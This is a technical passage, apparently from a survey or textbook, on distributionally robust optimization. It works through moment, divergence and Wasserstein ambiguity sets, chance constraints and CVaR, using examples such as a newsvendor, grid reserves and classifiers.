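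Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, extended the idea to many uncertain quantities at once. For an estimated mean vector μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\right] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma$$

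The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate μ̂. With one uncertain quantity, this means the true mean can differ from μ̂ by up to √γ₁ estimated standard deviations. The second condition limits the spread around μ̂ in every direction to γ₂ times the estimated variance.

Suppose the newsvendor estimates a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 from 50 days of sales. Two standard errors are about 5.7 for the mean and, if demand is roughly normal, about 40% for the variance, which gives γ₁ = 0.08 and γ₂ = 1.4. At a cost of 4, the robust order falls from 104.1 to 99.0. The drop is entirely due to uncertainty about the mean, since the extra variance slightly raises the order.

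As Kuhn and colleagues explain, Delage and Ye showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. When it does, the worst-case expected loss is at least as large as the true expected loss. The guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution that will apply in future, so it covers sampling error but not distribution shift.

Guarantees of this kind can be very loose. Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization*, bound the error in the mean by

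$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{N}}\left(2 + \sqrt{2\log(6/\delta)}\right)$$

where R is the largest possible size of an observation, N the number of observations and 1 − δ the confidence. For demand of at most 200, 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, this allows an error of 10 in the mean, about fifty times the standard error. The matching allowance for the variance is about 4,100, ten times the variance itself.

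Delage and Ye's set is popular partly because a computer can find the worst case exactly. Consider a quadratic function that lies above the loss for every possible z:

$$s(z) = s_0 + g^\top(z-\hat\mu) + (z-\hat\mu)^\top H (z-\hat\mu)$$

The expected value of s depends only on means and covariances. Its largest value over the set is s₀ + √(γ₁ gᵀΣ̂g) + γ₂ tr(HΣ̂), provided H is positive semidefinite (the matrix counterpart of a non-negative number) and γ₁ is no larger than γ₂. Since s is never below the loss, this value is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, and by duality the best choice of the quadratic s makes the two equal.

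The remaining difficulty is to check that s lies above the loss at infinitely many points. Suppose the loss is the largest of several linear functions α_k + β_kᵀ(z − μ̂), as the newsvendor's is. If z can take any value, s lies above the k-th function everywhere exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix} H & (g-\beta_k)/2 \\ (g-\beta_k)^\top/2 & s_0-\alpha_k \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0$$

One matrix condition per linear piece replaces infinitely many inequalities. A problem with such conditions is a semidefinite program, for which efficient solvers exist. In the newsvendor problem, the loss has a single kink, and s is a parabola that lies on or above it and touches it at two points. The worst-case distribution puts all its probability on those two demand values. *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP* (Delage, 2015) gives the general condition for known algorithms to work: the loss should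 be convex in the decision and piecewise concave in the uncertain quantities.

### Chance constraints

Some users care less about the average than about how often something fails. An electricity company may want the cheapest plan that leaves demand unmet at most 5% of the time. This is a chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y(\theta) \le b) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

where Y is the uncertain quantity, b its limit and ε the failure rate that the user accepts. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, date such problems to the 1950s and describe uses in stock control, portfolio choice and communication networks. They name two main difficulties. The distribution may be unknown, and the decisions that satisfy the constraint often form a nonconvex region, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution.

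A robust chance constraint must hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set. When the set fixes the mean m and standard deviation s of Y, both difficulties disappear for a single linear constraint. *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the standard argument, which starts from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's. For any t > 0 and a ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb{P}(Y-m \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-m+a)^2]}{(t+a)^2} = \frac{s^2+a^2}{(t+a)^2}$$

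because (Y − m + a)² is at least (t + a)² whenever Y − m is at least t. The right-hand side is smallest at a = s²/t, where it equals s²/(s² + t²). Requiring this to be at most ε gives

$$m + s\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}} \le b$$

So the plan must keep the mean at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below the limit. No smaller margin works for every distribution. At ε = 5%, a distribution can put probability 0.05 at 4.36 standard deviations above the mean and the rest at 0.23 below it. With any smaller margin, the plan would then exceed the limit 5% of the time, using the entire allowance. If Y = θᵀZ, its standard deviation is √(θᵀΣθ), which is convex in θ, so the requirement becomes a second-order cone constraint that standard solvers handle easily.

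If Y is normal, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations is enough at 5%, instead of 4.36, and 2.33 is enough at 1%, instead of 9.95. To illustrate the cost of the larger margin, suppose a grid operator buys reserve power at $10 per megawatt-hour to cover errors in a wind forecast. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 50 megawatts (MW).

| Target and margin | Reserve | Cost per hour | Failure rate, normal errors | Failure rate, exponential errors | Worst-case failure rate |
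|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, normal | 82 MW | $822 | 5% | 7.1% | 27% |
| 5%, robust | 218 MW | $2,179 | 0.0007% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1%, normal | 116 MW | $1,163 | 1% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 1%, robust | 497 MW | $4,975 | under 0.0001% | 0.002% | 1% |

The normal margin misses its target when errors are skewed, by a factor of 3.6 in the third row. But the robust margin is several times as large, and is far more conservative than the target requires under both ordinary distributions. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021) makes the same comparison for an energy system planning model and finds that the two margins differ by a factor of 2 to 5, depending on ε.

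Madani and colleagues tested robust constraints on simulated data, including a problem of steering an antenna array, and found failure rates below the prescribed level. This confirms the guarantee, but constraints with such a wide margin should pass the test easily. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how much worse the objective value is than under a less cautious plan.

The margin also appears in control and machine learning. *Recursively feasible Data-driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with additive disturbances* (2022) uses it to keep a controlled system within its limits, multiplied by a further factor because the covariance is an estimate. *Anomaly Detection Under Uncertainty Using Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach* (2023) applies it to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary data and flags points outside it.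 Each training point has its own mean and covariance, and the boundary incurs a penalty if it does not leave the Chebyshev margin around that point. *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Delage, 2011) applies moment-based sets more broadly, to portfolios, the mix of vehicles in a fleet and delivery routes.

### The link to conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits how often Y exceeds b but not by how much. Requiring CVaR, here the average of Y over the worst fraction ε of cases, to be at most b is usually stricter. If Y is normally distributed and ε is 5%, the CVaR limit requires b to be at least 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for the chance constraint.

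With only the mean and variance fixed, the two requirements coincide. CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds τ, of

$$\tau + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\tau)^+\right]$$

Replacing the expectation with Scarf's bound on unmet demand turns this into his newsvendor problem, with τ as the order and 1 − ε as the critical ratio. The solution is m + s√((1 − ε)/ε), the same margin as before. In the worst-case distribution, the worst 5% of outcomes all have the same value, so their average equals their lowest value. A user of a moment set therefore gets protection against the size of failures without a larger margin, but can't reduce the margin by giving up that protection.

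### Extra assumptions that shrink the margin

Much of the margin is needed only for oddly shaped distributions, so even a little knowledge of the shape can reduce it. The table gives the margin in standard deviations under various assumptions. Madani and colleagues derive the margin for symmetric distributions, and the rows for single-peaked distributions follow from classical refinements of Chebyshev's inequality.

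| Known about the distribution | Margin | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | √((1 − ε)/ε) | 4.36 | 9.95 |
| Also symmetric | 1/√(2ε) | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Also single-peaked | √(4/(9ε) − 1) | 2.81 | 6.59 |
| Also symmetric and single-peaked | √(2/(9ε)) | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| Normal | normal quantile | 1.64 | 2.33 |

At 5%, assuming both symmetry and a single peak removes most of the gap to the normal margin, and forecast errors often have roughly that shape. At 1%, the margin is still twice the normal one. Adding structural assumptions can also make the problem intractable. *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming* classifies combinations of moment bounds with symmetry, a single peak or independence by whether they lead to tractable problems.

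Known limits on the data can replace the variance. For independent errors that can't exceed given bounds, Madani and colleagues obtain a margin of √(2 ln(1/ε)) times the square root of the sum of the squared bounds, where each bound is multiplied by its coefficient in the plan before squaring. If each error is uniform between its bounds, the margin is 4.24 standard deviations at ε = 5%, hardly better than Chebyshev, but 5.26 at ε = 1%, compared with 9.95 for Chebyshev. The improvement depends on independence as well as on the bounds.

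Accounting for errors in the estimated moments, however, raises the 5% margin from 4.36 to 5.44, with the earlier allowances of 0.28 standard deviations for the mean and 40% for the variance.

### Several constraints at once

The operator of a power network may want all its lines to stay within their limits simultaneously with probability 95%. The simplest safe method divides the permitted 5% failure rate among the constraints. With ten lines, each gets 0.5%. The normal margin then rises from 1.645 to 2.58 standard deviations, while the Chebyshev margin rises from 4.36 to 14.1.

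Equal division is needlessly conservative when lines tend to fail together. Madani and colleagues model the dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Their copula has a parameter θ, which equals 1 for independence and increases with stronger positive dependence. With an equal split over ten constraints, their formula gives a margin of 13.9 at θ = 1 and 7.8 at θ = 2. The optimizer can also choose the split, but this makes the problem nonconvex, so they solve two convex approximations that bracket the answer. The smaller margin relies on the assumed copula, and the robust guarantee does not cover errors in that assumption. For example, the dependence between line overloads may differ between ordinary days and storms.

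### Chance constraints built from samples

Another option is to use the samples themselves instead of their moments. A Wasserstein ambiguity set bounds the total amount of probability moved away from the samples, weighted by the distance it moves. A chance constraint is violated when more than ε of the probability lies past the limit, and the way to get it there with the least movement is to shift the samples that are already closest to the limit.

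Suppose the grid operator has 100 recorded errors, a target of 5% and a radius of 0.1 MW. Moving five samples shifts 0.05 of the probability, so the constraint holds if the five samples closest to the limit are on average at least 0.1/0.05 = 2 MW away from it. As the radius shrinks, the required reserve approaches the one calculated from the sample alone, so the operator no longer holds extra reserve for distribution shapes that are inconsistent with the data.

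Samples that are already past the limit count as zero in that average. The optimizer has to choose which samples to allow past the limit, which makes the problem nonconvex. Replacing the chance constraint with a bound on worst-case CVaR avoids this choice, because those samples then count as negative distances. Madani and colleagues used this replacement in earlier work and describe the result for single constraints as convex but conservative. CVaR and the chance constraint agree exactly under a moment set, but not here.

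### When a moment set suits

Moment sets suit problems with little data but trustworthy moments. A shop about to launch a product has no sales history for it, but a buyer may be able to give a plausible mean and spread for demand. An engineer may know only the mean and variance of a component's error, from its specification. In the newsvendor problem at moderate critical ratios, the mean and variance are enough for a good decision.

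More data helps only up to a point. Even if γ₁ shrinks to zero and γ₂ to one as the sample grows, the margin at 5% is still 4.36 after ten million observations, because the ambiguity set still contains the two-point distribution that requires it. A histogram of a few hundred observations would have ruled that distribution out. A user can also fix higher moments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Moment Ambiguity Sets* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2021) solves such problems exactly if there is one uncertain quantity and the loss is a polynomial in it. With several uncertain quantities, its method generally needs a sequence of ever larger approximations.

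This lasting caution does not protect against distribution shift in general. Scarf's set allows almost any change in the shape of demand but none in its mean, which a new competitor would be likely to change. If mean demand falls from 100 to 80 and demand stays normal with the same spread, the newsvendor who ordered 104.1 units at a cost of 4 each earns 372 on average, while the best order would have earned 403.

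## Ambiguity sets defined by divergences

A divergence set uses the whole sample, whereas a moment set uses only a few averages from the data. The distributions in a divergence set can give some training examples more weight and others less, up to a limit, but they can't change the examples themselves.

### A limit on reweighting

Let w_i be the weight of example i, so that its probability changes from 1/n to w_i/n. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the ambiguity set contains all weights that satisfy

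$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w_i) \le r, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The first average is the f-divergence of the reweighted distribution from the empirical one. It is zero when every weight is one. The choice of f determines how much very large weights add to the divergence compared with moderate ones.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on nine training examples and 2.1 on the tenth. The mean loss is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The worst-case distribution puts more probability on the tenth example, and f and r determine how much more.

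The dual works as in the airport example, except that nature pays two prices, λ for divergence and η for total weight. The worst-case expected loss is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\ \eta}\ \lambda r + \eta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}\right), \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\,\{st - f(t)\}$$

The search is over two numbers instead of n weights, however large the sample. The solution also gives the worst-case weights, so each training step computes the losses, finds the weights and reduces the weighted average loss.

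### Three common choices

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(t) = t log t. Solving for η leaves

$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\ \lambda r + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right)$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ), which statisticians call exponential tilting. Fixing λ instead of the radius r gives a tilted loss, the training counterpart of multiplier preferences. With λ = 1, the tenth example gets 45% of the weight, and it would get 94% if its loss were 5.1 instead of 2.1. With r fixed, it would get the same weight in both cases, because the radius limits how much probability can go to a single example.

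The chi-square divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², so it limits the variance of the weights. The resulting increase in expected loss is the average of (w_i − 1) times the loss's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √r times the standard deviation of the losses, and it reaches that value when the weights are linear in the losses:

$$\text{worst-case mean} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{r}\; s, \qquad w_i = 1 + \sqrt{r}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s}$$

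where ℓ̄ is the mean loss and s the standard deviation. The formula holds only while no weight is negative. For three equally likely losses of 0, 1 and 2, it fails once r exceeds 2/3, and at r = 2 it gives 2.15, more than the largest loss. The correct calculation stops the lowest weights at zero.

For the third choice, let f be zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it, so that no example can count for more than 1/α times its original share. The price λ then drops out:

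$$\min_{\eta}\ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\ell_i - \eta,\ 0)$$

This is the CVaR formula from the previous section, where α is the size of the worst fraction. The best η is the loss at the edge of that fraction, and examples with smaller losses get no weight. In the ten-loss example, the worst fifth contains the loss of 2.1 and one loss of 0.1, so CVaR is 1.1.

| Ambiguity set | Probability of the large loss | Worst-case mean |
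|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution only (ERM) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| KL, radius 0.02 | 0.165 | 0.43 |
| Ratio of at most 5 (CVaR, worst fifth) | 0.50 | 1.10 |

### Penalizing variance

The chi-square and KL rows almost agree, and this is no coincidence. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, consider any f that is smooth near 1, scaled so that its second derivative there is 2, with a radius of ρ/n. As the sample grows, the worst-case mean approaches

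$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

A small radius keeps the weights close to one, so only the curvature of f at 1 matters. KL has half the curvature of chi-square, so half the radius has the same effect. The result does not cover CVaR, because its f is flat around 1. Since the standard error of the mean loss is s/√n, DRO scores each decision at its average loss plus √ρ standard errors, which is a natural allowance for sampling error.

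Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, credit Maurer and Pontil with the idea of adding the standard deviation directly to the training loss, and explain why this is hard to do. The standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex. Suppose the loss is |θ − X|, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. This loss is convex in θ, but its standard deviation rises from 0.75 at θ = 0 to 1.41 at θ = 2 and stays there for all larger θ, whereas a convex function can't rise and then level off. The standard deviation also penalizes unusually low losses, so raising the loss on the examples where it is lowest can sometimes improve the objective.

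With convex losses, the DRO objective is convex because the weights cannot be negative. Each reweighting gives a non-negative combination of convex losses, which is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. This maximum equals the mean plus the standard deviation penalty when the weights that give this formula are all non-negative, and is lower otherwise.

Duchi and Namkoong's main guarantee concerns bounded losses. With high probability, the true expected loss of the robust decision is at most

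$$\min_{\theta}\left\{ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta, Z)] + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta, Z))} \right\} + \frac{C\rho}{n}$$

where C is a constant. (They define chi-square with a factor of one half, so their radius ρ/n corresponds to 2ρ/n in the units used above.) The bound is useful when some decision has both a low expected loss and a low variance. For a linear model with d parameters, ρ has to grow roughly like d log n.

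They also construct a problem in which DRO beats ERM. The task is to estimate the median of a variable X that is 0 with probability 1/√n and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. ERM picks −1 or 1 whenever that value makes up more than half of the sample, and for n ≥ 20 its excess loss is at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. If |X| is subtracted from each loss, which doesn't affect ERM, the loss at the correct answer, 0, has no variance. DRO's excess loss is then at most 45 log(n)/n with high probability, but the constant is so large that this bound drops below 1/√n only above about 330,000 observations. DRO can also add a bias of order √(ρ/n) in classical problems where ERM is already efficient.

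Duchi and Namkoong's experiments on real data favour DRO, but the theory does not fully explain why. One task was to predict whether the HIV-1 virus cuts a protein at a given point. The dataset has 6,590 examples, of which 1,360 are positive, and the figures below are averages over 50 random splits.

| ρ | Test error | Error on positives | Error on negatives | Test logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
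| 0 (ERM) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 10,000 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

The error rate fell, mostly on the rarer class, while the logistic loss rose by more than 75%. The guarantee applies to the training loss, here the logistic loss, so something else must have lowered the error rate. Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain the improvement. The radius at the last setting, about 3.4 in the units used above, is also far outside the small-radius regime.

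On 804,414 Reuters news documents, they found a similar trade-off. For economics, the rarest of four categories, the share of documents that the classifier found rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, while the share of its economics labels that were correct fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. Both experiments used test data from the training distribution, so they provide little evidence about performance under distribution shift. They also don't show whether simply giving the rare class more weight would have worked as well.

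### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

Keeping the radius fixed as the sample grows serves another purpose, which is to limit the loss of groups within the population. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, restricting the distribution to that group multiplies the probability of each member by at most 1/α. CVaR at level α is therefore at least as high as the group's average loss, so minimizing CVaR limits the average loss of every such group, even if nobody knows who belongs to it.

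A chi-square set with radius 1/α − 1 also covers every group of that size. For α = 0.2 the radius is 4, and the worst-case mean in the ten-loss example is 1.5, compared with a CVaR of 1.1. The chi-square worst-case mean is higher because the set also includes distributions that concentrate weight on much smaller groups of examples.

Protecting unidentified groups makes estimation harder. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) proves lower bounds on the error of any method that estimates the worst-case loss from a sample. When f grows slowly, the divergence penalizes large weights only lightly, and the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

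If an event happens once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 misses it 37% of the time. Yet a KL set with radius 0.5 around the true distribution allows its probability to rise to 8.6%. A chi-square set with radius 1, which allows about the same small changes in the weights, limits it to 1.0%, and CVaR over the worst fifth limits it to 0.05%. If the event causes a very large loss, the KL worst case depends heavily on outcomes the sample may not contain.

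### Outcomes missing from the sample

Reweighting can't add an outcome that is absent from the data, such as the flooded tunnel in the airport example. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point out that some divergences are instead too permissive. Burg entropy, with f(t) = −log t, allows probability on unseen outcomes, but the amount depends only on the radius, so an absurdly extreme outcome can get as much as a plausible one.

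Their other objection is that f-divergences ignore how similar two outcomes are. They start from a photograph that has lost contrast and use its histogram of grey levels as the reference distribution. The true image's histogram has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the reference, while an almost black image's has only 2.33. Any KL ball around the reference that includes the true image therefore also includes the black one. The divergence compares the two probabilities at each grey level and ignores that neighbouring levels look alike. Wasserstein distance accounts for this similarity, and under it the true image is closer to the reference than the black one (30.7 against 84.0).

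A ball of reweighted samples never contains a continuous distribution, but it can still protect against sampling error. The user can set the radius so that the worst-case expected loss over the ball exceeds the true expected loss with a chosen probability. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong add that this worst case is easy to compute for any loss that is convex in the decision, whereas tractable Wasserstein formulations also restrict how the loss depends on the data. Neither advantage helps if future data will contain outcomes that are not in the sample.

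### Outliers and wrong labels

DRO raises the weight of examples with high losses, and some of those examples are errors in the data. With logarithmic loss, the model in the ten-loss example gives the tenth recorded label a probability of 12%. If there are two possible labels and the recorded one is wrong, the model's loss on the correct label is only 0.13, but CVaR over the worst fifth still gives half the weight to this mislabeled example.

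In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. CVaR and chi-square DRO both had lower accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ERM, and DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and DRO much worse.

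The label-flipping experiment is more convincing than the one that removes the hardest fifth of a dataset, because that removal discards difficult but correct examples along with the errors. *Contextures* (2025), which recounts these experiments, acknowledges that the removed examples are not all outliers.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each training batch, discards the highest fraction ε and applies DRO to the rest. They also prove that if the losses have a bounded fourth moment and a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary, the excess worst-case loss is of order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for chi-square, and that no method can improve on these rates in general. At 1% contamination the two factors are 0.03 and 0.32, before constants, so chi-square sets are considerably more sensitive to contamination.

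Besides COMPAS, the experiments used CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
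| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on DRO in all six comparisons, although the chi-square difference on CelebA was well within the margin of error. The gains over ERM on CelebA came with a large drop in average accuracy, from 95.0% with ERM to 82.2% with chi-square DORO.

These figures also depend on group labels, which DORO is supposed to do without. Zhai and colleagues chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without them. The theory also did not supply the right α, since the best value on CelebA was 0.25, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data.

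A high loss can come from a wrong label or from a small group that the model serves badly, and it's impossible to tell which from the loss alone. On CelebA, discarding 1% of the examples could remove the entire smallest group. Worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.5% and then declined.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) finds that training with smooth ambiguity aversion also overweights outliers, and adds a filter like DORO's. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes that a method combining DRO with outlier robustness should reduce to DRO when the data are clean and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no distribution shift. DORO's objective meets both conditions if the user sets ε and the radius correctly, but Zhai and colleagues note that minimizing the objective is generally difficult for neural networks.

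### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

People who use a classifier usually care about its error rate, which is the average loss when each mistake counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0. With this loss, the worst-case distribution has more probability on mistakes and less on correct predictions. For a given radius, the size of this shift depends only on the original error rate, and a classifier with a lower error rate also has a lower worst-case error rate. With a chi-square radius of 0.04, for example, an error rate of 10% becomes 16% and one of 12% becomes 18.5%.

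*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for f-divergence sets in general, choosing a model by its worst-case error rate is the same as choosing it by its ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) treats the optimization question as settled, since empirical risk minimization already minimizes the robust error rate on the sample, and studies how much data a learner needs.

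In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that the problem can persist with such a loss. If the model can represent any function and the learner knows the training distribution exactly, there is a robust solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For limited models and finite data, they prove a weaker result for binary classification. Any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which gives badly fitted examples more influence. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but doesn't change the goal of training.

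The weaker result means that a user can't count on a divergence set to produce a classifier suited to shifted data. The two classifiers can still differ, however. In Duchi and Namkoong's HIV experiment, a linear model trained with DRO made noticeably fewer mistakes on the rare class.

Hu and colleagues blame the freedom to reweight every example separately, so they remove most of it. The user sorts the training data into groups, for example by class or place of collection, and the ambiguity set allows only the proportions of the groups to change. They compared the methods on eight datasets with linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. On the Adult dataset, ERM had an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions within that radius. Ordinary KL DRO did no better, at 15.4% and 30.4%. The grouped version had an error rate of 18.7% without a shift and 19.1%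 under the worst one. It was trained for the same kind of shift that the test applied, so the result depends on the user choosing the right groups.

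## Ambiguity sets defined by Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein set allows training examples to move to new values, which a divergence set does not. It limits the average size of the moves, so small changes to many examples can reach the same limit as large changes to a few.

### Distance as the cost of moving probability

Suppose a shop recorded demand of 90, 100 and 110 on three days, so the empirical distribution gives each value a probability of 1/3. The least movement of probability that turns this into a distribution with equal probabilities on 90, 100 and 140 shifts the 1/3 at 110 by 30 units. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the probability moved times the distance it moves, which is 1/3 × 30 = 10. If 111 replaced 140, the distance would be only 1/3. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, because neither 111 nor 140 is in the sample.

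The general definition is

$$W_p(Q, P) = \left( \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z, Z') \sim \gamma}\left[ d(Z, Z')^p \right] \right)^{1/p}$$

where γ is a transport plan, a joint distribution of starting points Z′ that follow P and end points Z that follow Q. The user chooses the distance d between single outcomes. The order p, which is at least one, determines how heavily long moves count. For the move from 110 to 140, order one gives 10 and order two gives √(1/3 × 30²) = 17.3. Order infinity counts only the longest move and gives 30.

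A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within distance r of the reference distribution. At a radius of 1, we can move 1% of the probability by up to 100 units under order one, 10 units under order two and 1 unit under order infinity. Even a very small ball contains continuous distributions, since spreading each observation's probability over a short interval moves it only a short distance. The ball can also include distributions that give probability to the flooded tunnel, which no reweighting of the airport records could do. To use such a ball, the user first has to define the distance between a flooded tunnel and a busy road.

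### The duality theorem

For any finite order, the worst-case expected loss over the ball equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{ \lambda r^p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{z}\left[ \ell(\theta, z) - \lambda\, d(z, z_i)^p \right] \right\}$$

Each training example z_i may move anywhere, with a penalty of λ per unit of d^p, and it moves to the point where the loss minus the penalty is highest. As in the airport example, any λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound, and by the theorem, the best λ makes the bound exact.

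Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved a version of the result for order one, with a sample of vectors as the reference distribution. Blanchet and Murthy allowed more general costs, including costs that differ between a move and its reverse. Gao and Kleywegt proved the result for every finite order and any reference distribution, even when the outcomes are not vectors. They also showed that if a distribution attains the worst case, it can be reached by moving each example to a single place, except that one example may have to split its probability between two.

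If the shop stocks 119 units, it runs out when demand reaches 120, which happened on none of the three recorded days. With a Wasserstein distance of order one and a radius of 5, the worst-case distribution moves all the probability at 110 to 120, which uses 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 of the radius. The remaining 1.67 is enough to move 0.083 of the probability from 100 to 120. The worst-case probability of running out is therefore 1/3 + 0.083 = 0.417. The dual gives the same answer at λ = 1/20. The term λr is 0.25, the day at 110 gains 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 by moving, and the other two days gain nothing, so the total is 0.25 + 0.5/3 = 0.417.

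### From a worst case to a penalty

Some models can be trained without searching over distributions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) showed this for logistic regression in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*. This standard classifier predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from an input vector x. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = yβᵀx is the margin and β is the vector of coefficients. A large positive margin means a confident, correct prediction.

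Suppose the user trusts the labels, so only the inputs can move, and uses a Wasserstein ball of order one. The derivation has four steps.

1. Moving an input by a distance t changes βᵀx by at most t‖β‖\_\*. The dual norm ‖β‖\_\* is the largest value of βᵀv over all vectors v of length one or less. If the user measures distance by the ordinary Euclidean norm, the dual norm is also Euclidean.
2. The loss never rises faster than the margin falls. Moving an input by t therefore adds at most t‖β‖\_\* to its loss.
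3. The average move is at most r, so the average loss rises by at most r‖β‖\_\*.
4. Nature can get as close to this bound as it likes by moving a tiny share of the probability a very long way, since the slope of the loss approaches −1 for badly misclassified examples.

The result is

$$\sup_{W_1(Q, \hat P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \beta^\top x_i}\right) + r\, \|\beta\|_*$$

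which is the training objective of penalized logistic regression. With coefficients of 3 and 4, the Euclidean norm and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The table shows how nature approaches that figure when every training example has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13.

| Share of probability moved | Distance | Loss after the move | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.074 |
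| 1 in 100 | 10 | 48 | 0.479 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,998 | 0.4998 |

No distribution in the ball reaches 0.5, and coming close requires an implausible change, such as moving one example in ten thousand by a thousand units. Few people who add a penalty to a logistic regression are worried about such a change.

The choice of distance determines the penalty. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients. This gives the lasso penalty, which is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 in the example. Units matter too, because recording a feature in centimetres instead of metres makes the same physical change count as a hundred times larger.

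### Which penalties are exact

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) extended the argument to other losses, convex or not, whose slope is bounded and approaches that bound far from the data. The result covers the hinge loss of support vector machines and regression with absolute errors, where the outputs can move as well as the inputs.

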